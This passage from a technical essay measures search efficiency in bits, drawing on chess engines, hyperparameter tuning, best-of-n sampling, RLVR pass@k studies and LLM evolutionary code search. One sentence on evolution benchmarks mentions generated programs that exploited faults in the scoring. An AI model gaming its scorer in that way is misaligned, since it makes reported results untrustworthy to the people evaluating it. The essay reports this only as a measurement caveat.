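The time row also needs care because it compares hardware as well as programs. Stockfish couldn't have used the TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained in 2017 that AlphaZero was running on Google's supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. That was an exaggeration, since AlphaZero used thousands of chips only for training and played on a single machine. DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaZero*, compares the speed of each TPU to that of a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy. Romstad more fairly called the match a comparison of apples to orangutans, since the two programs used different methods and ran on different machines.

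The right unit of effort depends on the question. Positions are the right unit for comparing how well the engines choose where to search, and AlphaZero wins easily on that measure. Stockfish was more efficient in operations, which are the right unit for measuring how much computation good chess requires. AlphaZero does most of its searching for patterns inside its network, and a count of positions leaves out that work.

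### What a doubling is worth in Elo

Chess players have their own scale of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

Programmers have often measured how many points an engine gains when it gets twice as much time. *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, includes a series in which the first doubling gained 144 points and the second another 133. One participant fitted the series with an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. In long searches, the gain falls below the common rule of thumb of about 70 points per doubling. This happened to the engine Houdini 3 once it examined more than about four million positions per move, and to Stockfish 8, the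 version AlphaZero beat, at about one million.

*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the largest test of this kind with more than 110,000 games, found that the gain from each doubling kept shrinking until the curve was nearly flat. The far end of the curve is uncertain because the author could play only a few hundred games at 256 million positions per move. The chess program site rebel13.nl also found diminishing returns when Stockfish 9 played a copy of itself that had more time.

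The 2018 match supports the same conclusion. AlphaZero scored 57.45%, equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points. It lost this lead when its thinking time fell by a factor of between 10 and 30, or 3.3 to 4.9 halvings. Each halving lowered its rating by only about 11 to 16 points, a tenth of the gain from the first doubling in the forum's series.

In the same large test, Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat an opponent at the level of a top human player, and fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player. The author says Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per move against Kasparov, which would make Stockfish at least 11 bits more efficient. The improvement is probably larger, because according to other accounts Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second, not per move.

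### Why Elo points are not bits

An Elo rating can't be converted into optimization power because it contains no information about how rare a result is among all possible results. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and every 120 points doubles the odds in its formula, but this doubling isn't one bit of optimization power because the odds are those of beating a particular opponent.

A second problem is that draws compress the Elo scale. AlphaZero's lead was 52 points with draws counted, but its 155 wins and 6 losses alone would give it a lead of about 565. Strong engines draw more often, so the compression increases as they improve, which explains some of the decline in the gain per doubling. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, another TalkChess discussion, one participant compared the engine Gaviota with a copy of itself that could examine twice as many positions, and found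 that the gain per doubling fell much more slowly when he left out the draws. Another concluded that ordinary Elo is a poor measure of the quality of play when most games are drawn.

Some of the decline is probably real, though. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. An engine that already draws against everyone can't gain anything from more search time, and the returns to searching shrink quickly as an engine gets close to that ceiling.

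Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, which changes every time someone releases a new engine. Stockfish's developers warn in their FAQ that ratings from different pools are difficult to compare, and that measuring small differences at this level takes tens of thousands of games. A measurement in bits similarly depends on the reference distribution, but one can at least state that distribution.

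The choice of scale also affects the argument over whether an AI that invests computing power in improving itself would get rapidly growing or quickly vanishing returns. Yudkowsky (2013) discusses this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and mentions that people have used the history of chess programs as evidence. One position he describes is that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance.

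If performance is measured in bits, blind search makes exactly linear gains from exponentially growing effort. Whether chess does too depends on the scale. A steady 144 Elo points per doubling of effort would be a linear gain in Elo, but it would also multiply the odds of winning by 2.3 with each doubling, so the odds would grow faster than the effort. The same results can therefore support either pessimism or optimism, at least until the gain per doubling starts to shrink. It seems unwise to draw conclusions about returns to intelligence from the shape of an Elo curve without first explaining why Elo is the right scale.

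### Stockfish adopts a neural network

The contrast between a fast handcrafted engine and a slow neural one applied in 2018 but is now out of date. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, released in 2020, and its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in 2024.

The network, called NNUE, is far smaller than AlphaZero's. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so most of the network's input stays the same from one position to the next. Stockfish keeps the results of the first and largest layer and updates only the parts that changed. It can therefore keep the speed that alpha-beta search needs while using an evaluation learned from data. The biclique attack on AES avoids repeated work in much the same way.

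A measurement by the developers gives some idea of how much the new evaluation knows. They tested how many Elo points Stockfish gains from the tables of solved endings with up to six pieces. According to *Useful data*, a copy of a page from the project's wiki, the tables were worth 15.8 points to Stockfish 8 but only 2.7 points to Stockfish 15, and the drop is clearly visible from the version that introduced the network. The tables hold perfect answers from an exhaustive search, and a good enough evaluation has made them almost unnecessary. (The figures come from very fast games, and the shrinking effect of draws on Elo may account for part of the drop.)

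AlphaZero's approach survives in Lc0, an open-source engine that volunteers built to reproduce it. Stockfish, which still uses alpha-beta search, has won most of the top engine championships since 2020, usually with Lc0 among its closest rivals. The last versions of Stockfish without a neural network are now much weaker than either. Alpha-beta search was therefore not the weak part of the 2018 Stockfish. Silver and colleagues were right that AlphaZero's results called into question the belief that alpha-beta is inherently better for chess, but the results didn't show that it was inherently worse.

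In 2018, one could roughly assume that an engine examining many positions applied little knowledge to each. That assumption fails for an engine that examines tens of millions of positions a second and judges each with a trained network. The number of positions alone is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge guides a search.

### Chess without search

A neural network can also play without looking ahead. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from ten million games, using Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in each position. To play, the network scores every legal move, and the program picks the one with the highest score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against human players on the website Lichess.

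If each legal move counts as a try, the network makes about 35 tries per turn, so its baseline is about 5 bits. Stockfish searches 60 million positions a second, so it passes 35 positions in less than a millionth of a second. Measured by tries, the network would therefore be an extremely efficient searcher, although it is weaker than Stockfish is when Stockfish has a normal amount of time.

The network resembles the village idiot with the bank password in one respect, since Stockfish did the searching beforehand and gave it the answers. But unlike the idiot, who is helpless once the password changes, the network has to apply what it learned to new positions. Chess games usually reach a position that nobody has played before within a couple of dozen moves, so the network can't just look up Stockfish's answers.

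Whether the network is searching is partly a matter of taste. It compresses the results of a vast number of searches into a fixed calculation that takes the same time for easy and hard positions. Extra time can improve a search program's move, but it doesn't change the network's. Getting better moves from the network requires training a better one or adding search back.

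## Random sampling as the yardstick in machine learning

Machine learning researchers can often run a blind search, which would usually take too long to finish in chess or cryptography. They draw candidates at random, keep the best one, and count how many draws it takes to match a cleverer method.

This comparison is common in tuning a model's settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes in response to each batch of training data. Each try takes a lot of computation because it means training a model with one combination of settings and testing the result. Random search draws each setting from a range the researcher has chosen.

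### Sixty random trials

If a share *p* of the combinations are good enough, the chance that *n* random trials include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Sixty random trials therefore have a 95.4% chance of including at least one combination from the best 5% (*p* = 0.05, *n* = 60), however many settings there are.

The best 5% is a modest goal. It corresponds to 4.3 bits, while 60 trials reach 6.8 bits on average. The rule's target is below that average, but 60 trials are almost certain to reach it. Even the best 5% may be poor, though. If only one combination in a thousand works at all, 60 trials find one about 6% of the time.

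Random search can even beat grid search, which tries every combination of a few evenly spaced values for each setting. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the two. Suppose only one setting matters, and 5% of its range is good. A grid of nine combinations tests only three values of that setting, three times each, so it has about a 15% chance of hitting the good range. Nine random trials test nine different values and have a 37% chance, which makes grid search about 1.3 bits worse.

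### A handicap of one bit

Bayesian optimization is the main alternative to random search. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next combination of settings to try. Researchers often compare tuning methods by average rank across many data sets. These ranks show which method performs better, but not by how much.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) tested two Bayesian methods, SMAC and TPE, on 117 data sets with 110 hyperparameters, giving each method an hour per data set. Both ranked above random search, but random search with twice the budget ranked above every other method tested. The differences were small, with nearly all test errors within half a percentage point of random search's.

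Doubling the budget gives random search one extra bit, so the Bayesian methods' lead was less than one bit, at least by average rank. Jamieson, in *Hyperband*, a web page about the method, explains that the doubled budget was meant to quantify how small the lead was. He also answers the objection that an hour was too short for Bayesian optimization to learn anything. Random search had time for at least 200 tries on more than half of the data sets.

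Li and colleagues' own method, Hyperband, chooses combinations at random but stops training the bad ones early. In one example, it trains 81 combinations for one pass through the data, keeps the best 27 for three passes, then 9 for nine, 3 for 27, and 1 for 81. Each of the five rounds takes 81 passes in total, so ordinary random search could fully train only five combinations with the same amount of training. Testing 81 instead of five is worth up to 4 bits, provided bad combinations perform badly early in training. Hyperband also runs versions of this procedure that train each combination longer before dropping any, in case good combinations start slowly.

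In experiments, Hyperband was 6 to 70 times faster than random search, a lead of 2.6 to 6.1 bits. Like the biclique attack on AES, it reduces the computation per try but doesn't guide the choice of what to try. *BOHB* (2018) notes that Hyperband's advantage typically shrinks at large budgets because it draws configurations at random. BOHB instead uses Bayesian optimization to choose them.

In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk looking back on this work, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) concede that the combination works very well in practice. They also relay an account of developers tuning large language models by training several small models, enlarging the best ones, and repeating, which is much the same idea as Hyperband's.

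### A measured lead of seven bits

Leads over random search were larger in a 2020 competition, which Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. 65 teams submitted tuning programs, and the organizers ran them on 60 hidden problems. Each program had 128 guesses per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. A score of 0 meant that the program did no better than one random guess, and 100 meant that it found the best known settings every time.

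The organizers also ran random search 256 times on each problem. By pooling the runs, they could estimate how many random tries would match each program's average score.

| Program | Score | Random tries needed | Speed-up | Bits beyond random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (1st place) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 | 6.9 |
| Tiny, Shiny & Don (20th place) | 89.2 | 3,050 | 24 | 4.6 |
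| TuRBO (example supplied to teams) | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Hyperopt (example) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| OpenTuner (example) | 76.9 | 156 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 | 0 |

Sixty-one of the 65 teams beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a statistical model to guide their guesses. With 256 pooled runs, the largest measurable lead was 8 bits.

Hyperopt uses TPE, one of the two methods that lost to random search with twice the budget on the 117 data sets. The number of settings probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian methods do about as well as random search when there are many settings. The competition's problems had far fewer than 110. A tuning method's lead over blind search depends on the problem, just as the thief's lead in the earlier example depended on the lock.

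The winner's lead also depends on how random search draws its settings. One setting in the competition could range from 0.00001 to 0.1. Only about one value in 1,100 falls below 0.0001 if random search draws evenly from that range, compared with a quarter if it draws evenly on a logarithmic scale. If all the good values are below 0.0001, switching to the logarithmic scale is worth 8.1 bits, more than the entire lead. The organizers' random search used the logarithmic scale where the problem specified it, so whoever wrote the specification had already helped direct the search.

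They also hid the names of the settings so that programs couldn't reuse values that had worked on similar problems. When they later reran the programs with the names visible, several teams that had prepared for this improved greatly.

### Keeping the best of n answers

Language models also provide a blind baseline that people can run. A model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from probabilities it learned in training, so it can give different answers to the same question. In best-of-*n* sampling, a program draws *n* answers, scores them, and returns the best. With 1,024 answers and no ties, the best answer's expected rank is 10.8 bits, the same as for hashes.

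Researchers often use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the returned answers have moved from the model's original distribution. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-*n* makes each answer, averaged over the answers it returns.

Let *u* be the share of the model's answers that are at least as good as a given one. For an ordinary draw, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-*n* returns an answer with rank *u* if any one of the *n* draws has that rank and the other *n* − 1 are worse. It is therefore *n*(1 − *u*)^(*n*−1) times as likely to return that answer as a single draw, so

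divergence = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) E[ln(1 − *u*)]

For the returned answer, 1 − *u* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that number is −1/*n*. This gives

divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The result is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For *n* = 1,024, it is 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits.

The two counts fall on either side of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The expected rank is 0.83 bits above it because lucky draws raise the average. An answer in the top millionth, for example, scores 20 bits. The divergence cannot exceed 10 bits, because no answer becomes more than 1,024 times as likely. Most returned answers have a smaller increase than that, because they are returned only when no other sample is better. An answer exactly at the cutoff for the top 1,024th becomes only about 377 times as likely, which is 8.6 bits.

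The rank and divergence counts both rise by about one bit with each doubling of *n*, so either can serve as the baseline, but the searcher's score has to use the same count. Measuring best-of-1,024 by rank and subtracting the divergence would give blind search a skill score of 2.3 bits instead of zero.

The formula assumes that there are no ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model has just two possible answers, equally likely, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of one bit no matter how many times the model draws.

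### Trained models and more samples

Researchers now also use repeated sampling to test what training adds to a language model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that the original, or base, model can't.

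The study compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both models generated the same number of answers, *k*, for each problem, with *k* as high as 1,024 on some tests. The study then measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of the *k* answers was correct.

The trained models were well ahead when each model gave one answer per problem. With tens or hundreds of answers per problem, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 answers.

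The table shows how the result changes as training continues for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 821 mathematics problems held back from training. The last two columns give the equal-effort score, calculated from the averages over all problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lead at 1 answer (bits) | Lead at 256 answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 0 | 0 |
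| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 1.30 | −0.02 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 1.41 | −0.05 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 1.47 | −0.11 |

A trained model can do better than its base model with one answer per problem but worse with many, if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate with one answer rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 answers per problem, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first.

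On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce but does not give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one, did raise the success rate at every number of samples they tested.

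The claim that base models overtake trained ones is slightly too strong for the data behind it. In a comparison of six training algorithms, Reinforce++ was narrowly ahead of the base model on all three sets of problems when each model had 256 answers per problem. All six algorithms were ahead on the easiest set. These margins were at most 1.2 percentage points, so it is safer to say that the trained models' lead shrinks to almost nothing as the number of answers grows, and often reverses, especially after long training.

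### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One complaint is that pass@*k* rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also checked the reasoning on the hardest remaining questions by hand. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six questions that it had answered correctly and that they could judge.

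*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead used another language model to check the reasoning, and counted an answer only if both the result and the reasoning were right. It found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so ordinary pass@*k* can overstate its reasoning ability. Five sound solutions are too few to settle the matter, but an automatic checker can also make mistakes.

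Other replies accept the reversal but dispute its cause. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), RLVR does make some previously unsolvable problems solvable within 256 answers, but as training continues, a growing number of other problems stop being solvable, so a falling total doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Restricting training updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on easier problems could lower it.

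*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training uses eight attempts, all eight will fail 92% of the time. The model may then settle on a wrong approach before it produces a right one in training.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) tries to reconcile Yue and colleagues with Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead. With very many samples, pass@*k* depends almost entirely on the problems a model rarely solves, because it has already solved the others. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if training makes the model worse at those problems, but need not otherwise. Both sets of results can therefore be correct.

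A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar consensus that RLVR mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new abilities near the edge of what the model can do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of errors in arithmetic reasoning, which gives Yue and colleagues some support in a narrower case.

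The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' method more than their broadest conclusion. A trained model's score on a single answer can't show whether the model has learned something new or just become better at choosing among answers it could already produce. Comparing that score with repeated samples from the base model helps to distinguish the two. But a high pass@*k* is useful in practice only if someone can recognize the correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. When nobody can, a model that gets it right the first time is far more useful.

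### Evolving programs

Some systems use a language model to improve computer programs by a kind of evolution. The model writes several programs, a scoring program tests them, and the system shows the model some of the better ones and asks for improved versions. The alternative is to ask the model for a new program each time, without showing it earlier ones, and keep the best.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested plain repeated sampling and a method that shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. In every setting, at least one of these two matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system with the same budget. The second method isn't blind, since it uses earlier results, so this finding alone doesn't show that evolution adds nothing.

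A fair comparison also has to count the tokens used for each try. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. They found that comparing equal numbers of programs gave evolution about six times as many tokens as plain sampling, a hidden advantage of 2.6 bits. When they matched the number of tokens and removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution's advantage fell to 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, it was still 23 to 28%.

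Those percentages are in scores, not bits. If a task's scores are close to a ceiling, plain sampling might need many more tries to gain the last 5%, so a small advantage in score could still mean a large advantage in effort.

Comparing methods at only one budget can also be misleading, because the best method at one budget may not be the best at another. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the method that looked worst on one task with a single starting run was the best with 40 starting runs.

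Evolutionary systems also waste some of their effort repeating earlier work, like an attacker who keeps no record of failed keys. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines of code these systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs.

Evolution did better than plain prompting in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that manage mobile networks. Each method could propose 64 programs. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while plain prompting gained little after the first few draws. Slow progress is normal for blind search, since going from 16 draws to 64 is only two doublings, or two bits. The study matched the number of programs but not the number of tokens, so some of evolution's advantage may have come from extra computation.

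### Blind relative to what?

Repeated sampling from a language model is blind in the sense that each draw ignores the results of the others, but it is far less blind than generating random text. Yue and colleagues mention that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of tries.

Suppose an AIME question has a correct solution 1,000 tokens long, written in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The difficulty of the question depends enormously on where the random draws come from:

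| Source of the draws | Chance of success per try | Difficulty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, aiming for that exact solution | 1 in 2^17,200 | 17,200 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| A base model that is right 1% of the time | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| A trained model that is right 25% of the time | 1 in 4 | 2 |

The first figure is too high for the question as a whole, because many other texts would also be correct solutions, and nobody knows how many. Even so, the base model's lead can range from 3.3 bits to thousands of bits, depending on what counts as a correct answer. If only the final number counts, the lead over guessing numbers is 3.3 bits, a factor of ten. If the model has to write out a sound solution, the comparison has to be with random text, because guessing numbers can't produce one, and the lead grows to thousands of bits.

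The trained model is 4.6 bits ahead of the base model at one try. This gap measures what RLVR added. It leaves out everything the base model learned from its original training data, so it is a poor measure of how capable the whole system is.

If a system that evolves programs barely beats plain sampling from the same model, evolution has added little, though the model may already write good programs. A better model can raise the zero point set by plain sampling, so an evolutionary system could produce better programs every year while its lead shrinks.
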